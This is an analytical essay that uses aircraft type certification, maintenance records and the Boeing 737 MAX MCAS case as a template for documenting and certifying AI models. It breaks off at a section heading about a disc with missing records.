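# Aircraft certification and maintenance records as a template for documenting AI systems

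## What aircraft documents do, and what certifying an AI system would require

To certify an aircraft, an aviation authority approves its design and then approves each aircraft built to that design. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in Britain. In the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which shares the work with national authorities. The approvals rest on documents. One set defines the design and contains the evidence that it meets the safety rules. Another is kept for each aircraft from the factory until it leaves service, and shows whether that aircraft still matches the design. An aircraft may fly for decades under several owners, and a mechanic who has never seen it can still work out from its file what it is and what condition it is in.

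Developers of AI systems also write documents about their products, and European law will soon require more of them. Much like the mechanic, an auditor of a deployed AI model needs a way to establish what the system is, what evidence supports it and what has changed since. This is difficult because a developer can retrain a model, replace it overnight, or run it on different software without any visible sign to the user.

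### From design to aircraft to records

A manufacturer with a new aircraft first applies for a type certificate, which is the authority's approval of the design rather than of any individual aircraft built to it. The type design consists of all the drawings, specifications, processes and limits that define the product. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), sets out the US procedure. The applicant submits the type design with test reports and computations, and certifies that it has complied with the rules. The FAA must then find for itself that the design complies and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category.

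Rules can change during a project that takes years, so the manufacturer and the authority need to know which version applies. Both work from the certification basis, the dated list of rules, special conditions and exceptions against which the authority approves the design. In the US it starts from the rules in force on the date of application. An application for an airliner normally stays open for five years, and a manufacturer that overruns must reapply or accept rules from a later date. If a design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover adequately, the FAA writes special conditions for it. If a design does not meet a rule, the FAA can accept other factors that give equivalent safety. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that safety problems occur even in fully compliant aircraft, partly because the certification basis may have missed a risk, so it also asks applicants to declare that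 they know of no unsafe feature.

The public mostly sees the type certificate data sheet, a short summary of the certificate, its variants, its limits and the applicable rules. The CAA's *Approval of Part 21 aeroplanes* lists hundreds of these sheets with their issue numbers. The sheet for the Diamond DA 42, a light twin-engined aircraft, is at issue 42, and the list marks the sheet for the old HS 748 airliner as revoked in 2025. The underlying file is much less open. In the US the holder must show the type certificate to the FAA or to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, but the same rule gives airlines and the public no right to see it.

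A type certificate covers a design, so each aircraft also needs a certificate of airworthiness to establish that it is fit to fly. This certificate is valid while the aircraft conforms to its type design and its owner maintains it. The FAA requires less evidence before issuing one if the manufacturer holds a production certificate, which means that the FAA has approved its quality system, including its control of design data, suppliers and faulty parts. New aircraft from such a manufacturer receive airworthiness certificates without further proof, though the FAA may still inspect them. A manufacturer without a production certificate must present a statement of conformity for each aircraft, and the FAA inspects the aircraft before issuing the airworthiness certificate. In Europe, by contrast, EASA approves designs, while the country where an aircraft is registered oversees that individual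 aircraft, according to EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Continuing Airworthiness* (2022).

After delivery, the owner or operator becomes responsible for the continuing-airworthiness records, which show an aircraft's use, maintenance, modifications and installed life-limited parts (parts that must leave service after a fixed number of hours or flights). The eCFR's *§ 91.417 Maintenance records* distinguishes between the history of individual jobs and the current state of the aircraft. The entry for each job describes the work and gives the date, along with the signature and certificate number of the person who approved the aircraft's return to service. The owner may discard this entry after a year, or sooner if later work supersedes it. The owner must keep records of total hours, life-limited parts, safety orders and major alterations, and pass them to the buyer when the aircraft is sold. The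 British rule, the CAA's *M.A.305 Aircraft continuing airworthiness record system*, also requires the release certificate to be entered within 30 days after maintenance. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original visible.

Airworthiness directives are binding safety orders from an authority to correct an unsafe condition in identified aircraft or parts. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and considers the condition likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. An operator who ignores a directive commits a new violation with every flight. The directive still applies if the aircraft has been modified, and if the modification interferes with the prescribed repair, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another method.

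Airworthiness directives depend on both certification and maintenance records. When the FAA finds a fault in one aircraft, it can infer that the rest of the fleet may have it too, because it knows that the fleet shares a design. It can tell which aircraft still have the fault because each owner must record the directive's number, its revision date and the method of compliance.

Different parties write, approve and hold these documents:

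| Document | Writes it | Approves or issues it | Holds it | May inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type design | Manufacturer | Authority, through the type certificate | Manufacturer | Authority |
| Type certificate | Authority, around the manufacturer's data | Authority | Manufacturer | Authority; accident investigators |
| Data sheet | Authority | Authority | Authority, which publishes it | Anyone |
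| Certification basis | Authority; in the EU the applicant proposes it | Authority | Manufacturer and authority | Anyone, in summary on the data sheet |
| Certificate of airworthiness | Authority | Authority | Owner, and then the next owner | Authority |
| Continuing-airworthiness records | Maintenance staff and operator | The person who signs off each job | Owner or operator | Authority; accident investigators |
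| Airworthiness directive | Authority | Authority | Authority, which publishes it | Anyone |

### From data to weights to a product

An AI model begins as an architecture, which is a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure repeatedly runs a collection of data through this structure, adjusting the values slightly each time so that the outputs score better on some measure. The final values are called weights, and together with the architecture they make up the trained model. Developers of language models usually train the model to predict text first, then train it further to shape how it answers people.

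The serving stack is the software and hardware between a model's weights and its user. It includes the chips, the numerical code that carries out the calculations, the routing that decides which model receives a request, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A change to any of these can alter the answers even if the weights stay the same. A model is called "frozen" if its weights no longer change once the developer has verified it, but the product that contains it can still change every week, and so can the answers.

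Engineers handle this sort of problem by naming configuration items, which are the things they place under version and change control because the approved behaviour depends on them. On an aircraft, a configuration item might be a drawing or a piece of flight software. For an AI system, the weights clearly qualify, and the system prompt, routing rules and numerical code seem to as well. Listing these items is probably the most important step in describing an AI system for certification, because anything left off the list can change without anyone having to report it.

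The two chains differ in what counts as the design. An aircraft's design is a description, and manufacturing introduces variation into each aircraft built from it, so US manufacturers must normally flight-test every one. For an AI model, the design is the weights file itself, which can be copied exactly. Comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, shows within minutes whether two copies are identical. Checking that a copy of the weights conforms to the design is therefore far easier than checking that a wing does.

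The closest counterpart to an aircraft's type design is a model's weights together with a full description of the serving stack, with the data and training procedure as supporting evidence. The training procedure cannot serve the same purpose as an aircraft's drawings, because running it twice on the same data will usually produce different weights. Training involves random choices, and the order in which parallel chips add numbers can vary. An authority that approved only the procedure would therefore not have approved any particular model.

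An engineer can also calculate from drawings roughly what load a part will bear. Nobody can yet do the equivalent with a large model's weights, so the case for an AI system depends heavily on tests, and the details of what the developer tested matter a great deal. Under EASA's procedure, the applicant states before a certification test whether the test specimen conforms to the proposed design, and lists and justifies any differences. If the design changes after the test, the applicant compares the final version with the tested one and may have to repeat the test. An AI developer faces the same problem if it evaluates an early version of the weights and releases a later one, or tests a model without the filters its customers will encounter.

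AI developers already document some of this. A model card is a developer's report on a model, and a system card is a similar report on a model together with its safeguards. Developers usually publish both at release, and no authority has to approve them first. The technical file is the documentation that the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to prepare, keep current and show to authorities. These systems include those that assess creditworthiness or act as safety components in certain regulated products. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the file must demonstrate compliance and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess compliance. Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU member states designate to check products against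 EU rules.

### Certifying a product, an organisation, or oneself

People use "certified" for several arrangements that offer quite different assurance. In product certification, an outside body examines a particular product or design and attests that it meets stated requirements. Management system certification concerns how an organisation works. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that covers matters such as an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that does not identify any of its models by version or attest that any of them is safe. With self-declared conformity, the maker judges its own product and signs a statement that it complies.

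Aviation uses all of these, but approving an organisation does not replace examining its product. EASA normally requires a company to hold a design organisation approval before it can obtain a type certificate, with lighter routes for small aircraft, and the company must still demonstrate that the design complies. Self-declaration is used for some light aircraft. Under the US rules in the eCFR as of June 2026, the manufacturer of a light-sport aircraft signs a statement that the aircraft meets a named industry standard. The FAA still inspects the aircraft, and the manufacturer must promise the agency unrestricted access to its facilities and commit to correcting safety problems in service.

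As of December 2026, mainly the weaker forms are in use for AI. Accredited auditors issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and developers publish their own cards. Product-level approval exists mainly where the law already required it for the product containing the AI, as with medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorises individually. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to produce documentation, but it does not require these models to obtain a certificate before release.

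The Act provides for conformity assessment of high-risk systems, but that part is not yet in force. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives the dates as amended this year as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Most providers of stand-alone systems will then assess their own systems. An AI system inside a product such as a medical device will go through that product's assessment procedure, with the Act's requirements added.

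The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, citing late designation of assessment bodies and a lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that give a provider a recognised way to show compliance. Both problems remain. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman was still pressing the Commission about the organisations developing those standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation under the Act might begin in early 2027. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that the inspection company DEKRA is the first accredited to audit high-risk biometric AI. Accreditation is a finding that DEKRA is competent to do the work, but a member state must also designate it before it can act as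 a notified body.

### Four tests of a record

We can compare an aircraft's records with an AI model's by asking four questions about each. The questions assess the records, not the safety of the aircraft or model, because a badly designed aircraft can have perfect records.

The record should identify exactly what the authority or developer approved. EASA requires adequate identification of every type design, and expects every compliance document to have a reference and an issue date. A product name isn't enough to identify an AI system, because a developer can change the system and keep the name. The record would need a hash of the weights and a version number for every other configuration item.

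To reproduce the evidence, an outsider would have to run the same tests on the same weights, in the same serving stack and with the same scoring, but would not have to repeat the training. In aircraft certification, EASA may carry out a test itself, and the applicant may not alter the specimen between declaring its conformity and handing it over. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a successful repeat would match the reported failure rate within a stated margin, but not necessarily each answer.

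An aircraft's file lets a reader trace the alterations and repairs that led from the approved design to the aircraft's current state. A comparable log for a model would give the date, author and reason for each change to a configuration item, and list the tests the developer reran afterwards. It would also have to include changes made by other companies, such as a cloud provider's updates to the numerical code.

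Whether someone can find every affected copy of a faulty model depends a good deal on how the developer releases it. A company that runs a model only on servers it controls can, in principle, list every copy and replace them all within hours, faster than any airline could repair a fleet. If the company publishes the weights for download, nobody keeps a register of who has them. Other developers may also have trained new models from the faulty one, and those can inherit the fault under a different name and hash.

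## The Boeing 737 type certificate and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 airliners all fly under a single type certificate, number A16WE. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2005) dates the approval of the first model, the 737-100, to 15 December 1967. Boeing has since lengthened the aircraft and changed its engines, and the FAA has amended the certificate each time instead of issuing a new one. A draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report*, which concerns pilot qualifications, lists seventeen models under A16WE, and one pilot qualification covers them all. The 737-100 was 28.65 metres long, while the 737-9 measures 42.11 metres and can carry up to 220 passengers.

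In March 2017 the FAA amended type certificate A16WE to add the 737-8, the first of the 737 MAX family. Two 737-8s crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then examined the certification documents in far more detail than the public normally sees, and described how a safety file had not been kept up to date with changes to the aircraft.

### The four parts of a type design

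The CAA's *21.A.31 Type design* gives the British text of the rule on what a type design must contain. The EU rule has the same number, and its US counterpart, 14 CFR 21.31, covers much the same ground. There are four parts:

- Drawings and specifications, with a list of them, that define the configuration and design features that the manufacturer showed to comply with the rules. The list allows a reader to notice that a drawing is missing.
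- Information on materials, processes and methods of manufacture and assembly. A factory could follow a drawing exactly and still make a weak part by using the wrong alloy or heat treatment.
- The approved airworthiness limitations, which are the mandatory section of the maintenance instructions. For the 737 they list the life-limited parts and the required inspection intervals.
- Any other data that someone would need to judge, by comparison, whether a later aircraft of the same type is airworthy.

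The last of these may be the most useful for AI. A developer could keep a fixed set of inputs and the approved version's range of outputs for them, and an auditor could run the same inputs through a deployed copy to check whether it still behaves the same way. This comparison might reveal a change in the serving stack, which a hash of the weights would not.

Type design data must remain readable for decades. The engineering standard ARP9034, from SAE International, covers storing digital design data so that a company can retrieve and use them for the life of a type certificate, which SAE puts at 50 years or more. The 737's certificate, A16WE, is nearly 59 years old. The software that opens a three-dimensional model today may not exist in 2070, so the standard also covers how a company manages changes in technology and which tolerances, specifications and configuration data it must keep with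 the shapes. An AI model's weights present a similar problem, because they are useless without code that can load them, and engineers may have to rewrite that code for new chips.

### What the data sheet includes and omits

EASA publishes its own data sheet for the 737. Issue 29 (EASA, 2025) has 118 pages, each with a warning that copies are uncontrolled and that readers should check the revision online. For the MAX, it lists the exit dimensions in millimetres, the tyre sizes, the maximum weights, the fuel capacity and the coldest permitted fuel temperature. It identifies each model's type design by a single Boeing document number, such as D926A006 for the 737-8, and refers readers to the flight manual for airspeed limits.

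The sheet also contains a one-sentence description of the MAX as a low-wing jet with a conventional tail and two engines under the wings, identical to the sentence for the 1967 model. An engineer who wanted to know how the flight-control software differed between the two would have to start with Boeing's own documents.

The sheet gives much more detail about the certification basis. EASA lists "reversions", its term for cases where it let Boeing meet an older version of a rule. The MAX reverted at least partly to the original US text for fasteners, windshields and the general rule on equipment and systems. Some exceptions also restrict later work. Boeing did not have to meet one modern security rule in full because the MAX already had suitable features, but later modifications must not reduce the separation between the aircraft's flight-critical systems.

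The FAA's sheet for the MAX was less reliable on this point, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had convened this panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities after the second crash. The panel found that the sheet listed exceptions for about 40 rules but none for the rule on equipment that pilots use, which implied that the whole aircraft complied with that rule. Boeing had applied it only in part. The reviewers also needed considerable background knowledge to work out which provisions of the rule on cockpit alerts the MAX met. They established that it met five provisions of the latest version and two substitute conditions, which the sheet called "additional design requirements and conditions", a term that FAA guidance did not define.

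### How an authority approves a change

Under the US rules in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change to a type design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Any other change is major. A company can approve minor changes by an FAA-accepted method before sending the agency any data. For a major change, the company must submit the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, explain how it showed compliance, and sign a statement of compliance.

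Classifying changes by effect would suit AI better than classifying them by size, because one sentence added to a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour more than a large software update. However, someone must judge the effect before running the tests that would reveal it.

The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires an application for a new certificate, rather than an amendment, if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it needs a substantially complete investigation of compliance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's guidance on this rule focused on large structural changes. Under that guidance, neither new software nor a new role for the pilots would count as "substantial".

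For a change that stays under the old certificate, the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which version of each safety rule applies. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. The applicant may use an older version in any of these cases:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant. It must consider the change together with earlier relevant ones, so that a company cannot avoid the current rules by splitting a redesign into small steps. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction do not survive it, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.
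- The FAA finds that the change does not affect the area or component in question.
- The change does affect it, but the FAA finds that meeting the newer rule would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical.

The applicant generally cannot use a version of a regulation older than the one already in the type certificate. The FAA can also add special conditions for novel features, as it does for new designs.

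The FAA adopted this approach in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) because manufacturers were developing fewer new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. The 2000 text required an applicant to show that the "changed product" complied. A 2012 amendment replaced this with "change and areas affected by the change". *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the FAA had never intended applicants to certify the entire product again, and that the new wording matched existing practice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review interpreted the rule's purpose differently, holding that an authority should start by assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft, and that the applicant should then show which parts are unaffected.

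That disagreement matters for a retrained model. An aircraft manufacturer can argue that new engines do not affect the cabin doors, because it knows how the two are connected. Retraining can adjust every weight in a model at once, and nobody can point to a region of the weights that contains, say, its refusal to help with weapons. To support a claim that some behaviour is unaffected, a developer would have to test it again. The reviewers' starting assumption therefore seems right for AI, even if it is too demanding for aircraft.

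### Which rules applied to the MAX

The MAX's certification basis combined rules from 1967, rules in force when Boeing applied, and versions from the years in between. It also included some later rules that Boeing chose to meet, along with the usual special conditions and exemptions. The reviewers found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the existing rules and guidance in assembling it. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative of the earlier 737s.

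Official documents give different dates for Boeing's application, and that date determines which rules apply by default. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2016) gives 27 January 2012, while the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives 30 June 2012. The five-year limit on applications may explain the difference. An application from January 2012 would have expired before the FAA's approval in March 2017, so Boeing may have had to move to a later date. A reader who had only one of the documents could get the default rules wrong.

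Boeing justified its exceptions largely by the MAX's similarity to its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation. It argued that differences between the cockpits might confuse pilots who moved from one to the other. The reviewers objected that some airlines, including Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and that some pilots, including the first officer on the second aircraft to crash, flew the MAX without first flying the Next Generation.

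The phrase "areas affected by the change" also left out a critical part, a vane on the 737's nose that measures the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Boeing had not altered this sensor, and none of its changes affected how the sensor worked, so the rule did not call for examining it again. But new software now depended on its readings. The reviewers recommended that authorities also examine "areas affecting a change".

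### How MCAS grew

That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It ran in the flight control computer and moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that helps set whether the nose points up or down. Because of its aerodynamics, the MAX risked failing US handling rules in tight turns at high speed. MCAS addressed this by moving the stabilizer to change how the control column felt to the pilot. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because the company had already used a version of it on a military tanker based on the 767.

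During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, in which the wing meets the air too steeply and loses lift. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds by adding values to a table in the software. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS had evolved from fairly benign into "a much more aggressive system". It could now act in ordinary slow flight with the flaps retracted, including the climb after take-off.

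MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor because it lacked the cross-check between several sensors that many flight-control functions have. Its authority was also not limited to match the danger. If the sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with this. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move the stabilizer just over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot could overcome. Boeing also assumed that the crew would return the aircraft to balanced flight after each activation, and concluded that several activations were no worse than one. The reviewers found no studies to support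 the FAA's reaction times, but they found a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Test pilots know which fault is coming and what to do about it, so their performance is a poor guide to how an airline crew will perform on a routine flight.

The compliance calculations used other favourable figures. One rule required Boeing to show that a pilot could recover after the stabilizer had moved the wrong way for three seconds. Boeing used the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gave a movement of 0.6 degrees. At MCAS's rate, the movement would have been 0.81 degrees, about a third more.

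For a failure classed as "hazardous", Boeing had to show a probability no greater than one in ten million. It multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by one in a thousand, which flight-test guidance gave as the chance that the aircraft is in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. MCAS could therefore meet the requirement with a failure probability of one in ten thousand. The reviewers considered this non-standard because they believed the guidance gave the figure to help choose flight tests, not to support such calculations.

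### The documents that did not follow

Boeing recorded the requirements for the MCAS software in lettered revisions, so the reviewers could compare the software's history with that of its safety analysis:

| Revision of the requirements | What MCAS covered | Safety analysis the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| C | High speeds only, as on the tanker | System safety assessment, and an analysis of single and multiple failures |
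| D | Low speeds added during flight tests | None |
| E | The version in the certified 737-8 | None |

Boeing had decided that no new assessment was necessary because it considered high-speed flight the critical case. Its analysis of failures across the whole aircraft covered a single worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated this case as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS. As a result, nobody examined closely enough what MCAS would do if only one sensor failed, which was less severe but more likely.

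The documents Boeing sent to the FAA had similar gaps. Some certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment never described MCAS's extension to low speeds. Many of the MAX's documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several. Boeing kept important assumptions in internal "coordination sheets" that the FAA did not receive. Some FAA staff may have heard about MCAS in briefings, but the reviewers concluded that staff could not have learned from the submitted documents which signals it used or how much authority it had.

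The FAA had authorised a unit within Boeing to approve much of the certification work on its behalf. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated them to Boeing's unit. The reviewers believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

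The pilots' documents also omitted MCAS. A draft of the flight crew operating manual described it, but the description was removed during certification. As a result, the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of the function. The FAA approves a separate airplane flight manual, but FAA guidance had let Boeing put most operating procedures in the operating manual, which the agency does not approve. Boeing could then change those procedures without the FAA's permission.

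### Findings, replies and the 2020 law

Lion Air flight 610, the first MAX to crash, went down near Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that added instructions to the flight manual for responding when the stabilizer moves uncontrollably. Like the original safety assessment, the directive depended on pilots recognising the fault and responding correctly. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX in the US three days later. It also set up a board of independent specialists to evaluate Boeing's redesign of MCAS, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes.

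The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the authorities had followed the changed product rule and that the rule was inadequate. The rule worked well enough for separate changes, but it did not deal properly with the cumulative effect of many changes, the interactions between systems or how people would respond. Members recommended that authorities evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, and set criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards. Seven years later, in August 2026, the text of the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, still referred to "the change and areas affected by the change".

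*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reached harsher conclusions. It blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also argued that the FAA had become too close to Boeing. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

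Boeing and the FAA responded that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The technical reviewers' findings largely support this for the choice of rules, but are less clear about whether the MAX met all of them. For instance, the reviewers could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance with the current rule on autopilots, and they asked the FAA to look again at that rule and two others. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treated the defence as an argument for reform, reasoning that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" if an aircraft that complied with the rules could crash twice in five months. Hart made a milder version of this point in his letter to the FAA, writing that as systems become more complex, the rules are less likely to anticipate every way the systems can interact.

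Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which added requirements for safety assessments and evaluating how pilots interact with aircraft systems. The fleet is still changing as a result. When the FAA amended A16WE in August 2026 to add the smaller MAX 7, it listed the work it had performed or reviewed directly, including flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It also mentioned changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system (FAA, 2026).

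The MAX 10 followed in October. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), it is the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements and has an improved angle-of-attack system. Its approval set deadlines for the rest of the family. Any 737 newly certificated from October 2027 must have the improved protections, and airlines must update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash. The changes include a system to deal with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence erroneous stall and overspeed warnings.

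### Matching the file to the product

The MAX's certification file would probably have passed a check for missing documents. It contained a safety assessment for the relevant system, and the FAA requires all formal issues to be closed before it grants a certificate. But the assessment described Revision C of the MCAS requirements, and the aircraft flew with Revision E. An auditor could have found the mismatch by comparing the revision letters, without understanding how MCAS worked.

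An AI auditor could do the same if each test report listed the version of every configuration item the developer tested. The auditor would compare those versions with the ones in service. This takes little work, and a developer could automate most of it.

It would not have been enough for the MAX, however, because Boeing knew that MCAS had changed and chose not to update the assessment, judging that the change did not matter. A useful file would also have to record each decision not to repeat a test, including who made it and why. Someone outside the design team would need the time and authority to disagree. A reviewer who saw the sentence "high-speed flight is the critical case" beside a table of new low-speed values might well have asked for the evidence.

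The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs a new assessment. Boeing added some numbers to an existing table in an existing function, using a sensor it had not changed. Similarly, an AI developer could give an already tested model permission to send emails. The weights would be identical and the earlier test results would still be accurate, but an error that once produced a bad paragraph could now reach a customer. Like Boeing's engineers, the developer might see no need for a new assessment because the model itself had not changed.

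### The missing certification basis

The investigators could be specific about the MAX because it had a certification basis, an agreed list of rules it had to meet. They could name the rule on pilot equipment, identify its version, and show that Boeing had not applied it to MCAS. Even where the data sheet was wrong, they had that list to compare it with.

No authority has published a dated list of technical requirements, with pass marks, that a general-purpose AI model must meet before release. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, revise them between releases, and report the results in system cards. A certificate for one of these models would show that somebody had examined it, but readers would not know what the model had to do to pass, or whether a rival's certificate meant the same thing.

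This is partly because the rules would be hard to write. An aviation authority can set a limit of one in ten million for hazardous failures because it can assume that everyone knows what an airliner is for and what counts as a failure. People use a chatbot for homework, medical questions and programming, and the same answer can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. A regulator could still begin with a narrower list of specific dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. For each one, it would need to specify the version of the test, the scoring method, the highest acceptable failure rate and the safeguards in place during testing. It would also need an equivalent of aviation's special conditions for abilities that nobody foresaw when writing the list.

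Exceptions for older designs would probably have to be much rarer than in aviation. The 737 could keep some of its 1960s rules because a fastener still does roughly what it did then. AI tests go out of date far more quickly, since newer models may pass them easily or may have been trained on the answers. If a regulator let a retrained model be certified against the tests its predecessor had passed two years earlier, the model could comply in full with tests that no longer measured anything useful. The US system for approving planned changes to medical AI avoids some of this problem by setting the tests for each update in advance, but it works for devices with a defined medical purpose. For a general-purpose model, the regulator would have to decide what each test should contain and when it expires.

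## Engine part histories, the AOG Technics forgeries and the Alaska Airlines door plug

Boeing's safety file for the 737 MAX failed because it described an earlier version of the design. An aircraft with a sound design can also become unsafe if its own records are wrong, because mechanics rely on them to decide which parts to replace and what to inspect. From 2019 to 2023, a British parts trader, AOG Technics, sold engine parts with forged certificates. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened a panel on a new 737-9 without creating the record that would have led to an inspection. The panel came off in flight less than four months later.

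Some AI developers now use bills of materials, which list what went into a model, and cryptographic signatures, which show whether anyone has altered its files. Either would have helped with some, but not all, of what went wrong in these two cases.

### What an operator keeps and hands over

Under 14 CFR 91.417 (eCFR), US owners' current-state records must also include the aircraft's inspection status and the time since the last overhaul of each item that needs one on a fixed schedule. If an inspector gives the owner a list of defects, the owner must keep it until a mechanic has repaired the defects and approved the aircraft's return to service.

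Angle of Attack's *Transfer of Maintenance Records* quotes the companion rule on sales, 14 CFR 91.419. The seller must hand over the entries for individual jobs as well as the current-state records. The buyer may let the seller keep physical custody of the job entries, but is still responsible for producing them if the FAA or the NTSB asks.

The European rule, M.A.305, requires more. In the British version, the CAA also asks for the current weight and balance report and a list of deferred defects (faults the operator has postponed repairing). Operators must keep the technical log for 36 months. They must keep detailed records of scheduled maintenance for at least 36 months, and until later work of the same scope replaces them. Sofema Online's *EASA Changes to the Requirements for Continuing Airworthiness Records (CAW)* gives lightning strikes, hard landings and long-term storage as examples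 of unusual events that can also belong in the file.

Before EASA proposed the rule's present structure, incomplete technical records had led to a wrong assessment of an aircraft's airworthiness, and Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch had recommended keeping maintenance and overhaul records until the aircraft or part reached the end of its life. The rule does not require this for ordinary work, but operators must keep a separate in-service history for each life-limited part. *NPA 2025-12(B)* (2025), a set of amendments proposed by EASA, would make it explicit that this history must be kept for at least 12 months after an aircraft permanently leaves service. This matters because companies often dismantle retired aircraft and sell the engine parts, which may have years of use left.

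The same proposal clarifies that a mechanic's signature on a certificate of release to service covers the maintenance the certificate describes, and does not necessarily mean that the whole aircraft is airworthy. Someone else, usually the operator or a company it hires, has to know the aircraft's full configuration and check that all the necessary work has a release.

### Why the count starts at the factory

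A disc in a jet engine holds a ring of blades and spins thousands of times a minute. Every flight loads and unloads the metal, and the resulting fatigue may be invisible until a crack has formed. If a disc bursts, pieces can go through the engine casing and into the aircraft. Manufacturers therefore limit each disc to a set number of flight cycles, usually counted as one take-off and landing each. An operator must retire the disc at that limit even if it looks perfect.

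In US law, eCFR's *§ 43.10 Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts* uses "life status" to mean the number of cycles or hours a life-limited part has accumulated. AviationPros' *Maintenance Records* points out that an operator who doesn't know this total cannot show that the part is still within its limit.

The total must be counted from manufacture because fatigue begins then, but the law is less strict about the supporting records. In 2009 a lawyer for an Arizona company, Phoenix Heliparts, complained that the local FAA office was demanding "back to birth" records, meaning an unbroken paper trail from the factory. The FAA's lawyers agreed with her in *Determining Life Status of Life-Limited Parts* (2009). An operator must show with "a sufficient degree of certainty" that the recorded time is correct. The FAA would require a trail to the part's origin only if the records were too incomplete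 to establish that time, which it expected to be rare.

European regulations don't use the term "back to birth" either, according to EASA's *Is there any European requirement to maintain the back-to-birth traceability* (2021). They require a log card for each life-limited part, with all the relevant information on it.

Buyers often want more documentation than the law requires. Bentley (2016), writing for the aviation training company Sassofia, attributes this to leasing companies that want to protect the value of their assets. According to Sassofia (2021), a full file contains the manufacturer's original certificate, a list of every operator and workshop that has had the part, and a certified record of its hours. It also includes a statement that the part has not been in an accident or incident.

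Parts are most likely to lose their history while they are off an aircraft. Congress told the FAA to deal with this, and since April 2002 anyone who removes a life-limited part has had to control it in a way that deters others from installing it past its limit. They can update a recordkeeping system, attach a tag, mark the life status on the part itself, store the part separately from usable ones, or damage it beyond repair. Unless they destroy the part, they must pass the record on when they sell it. The FAA explained in *Safe Disposition of Life Limited Aircraft Parts* (Federal Register, 2002) that faulty documents could mislead an installer about how much life remained. Manufacturers already had to mark each of these parts permanently with a part number and a serial number, which installers use to match a record to the part.

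### A disc with 14 missing months

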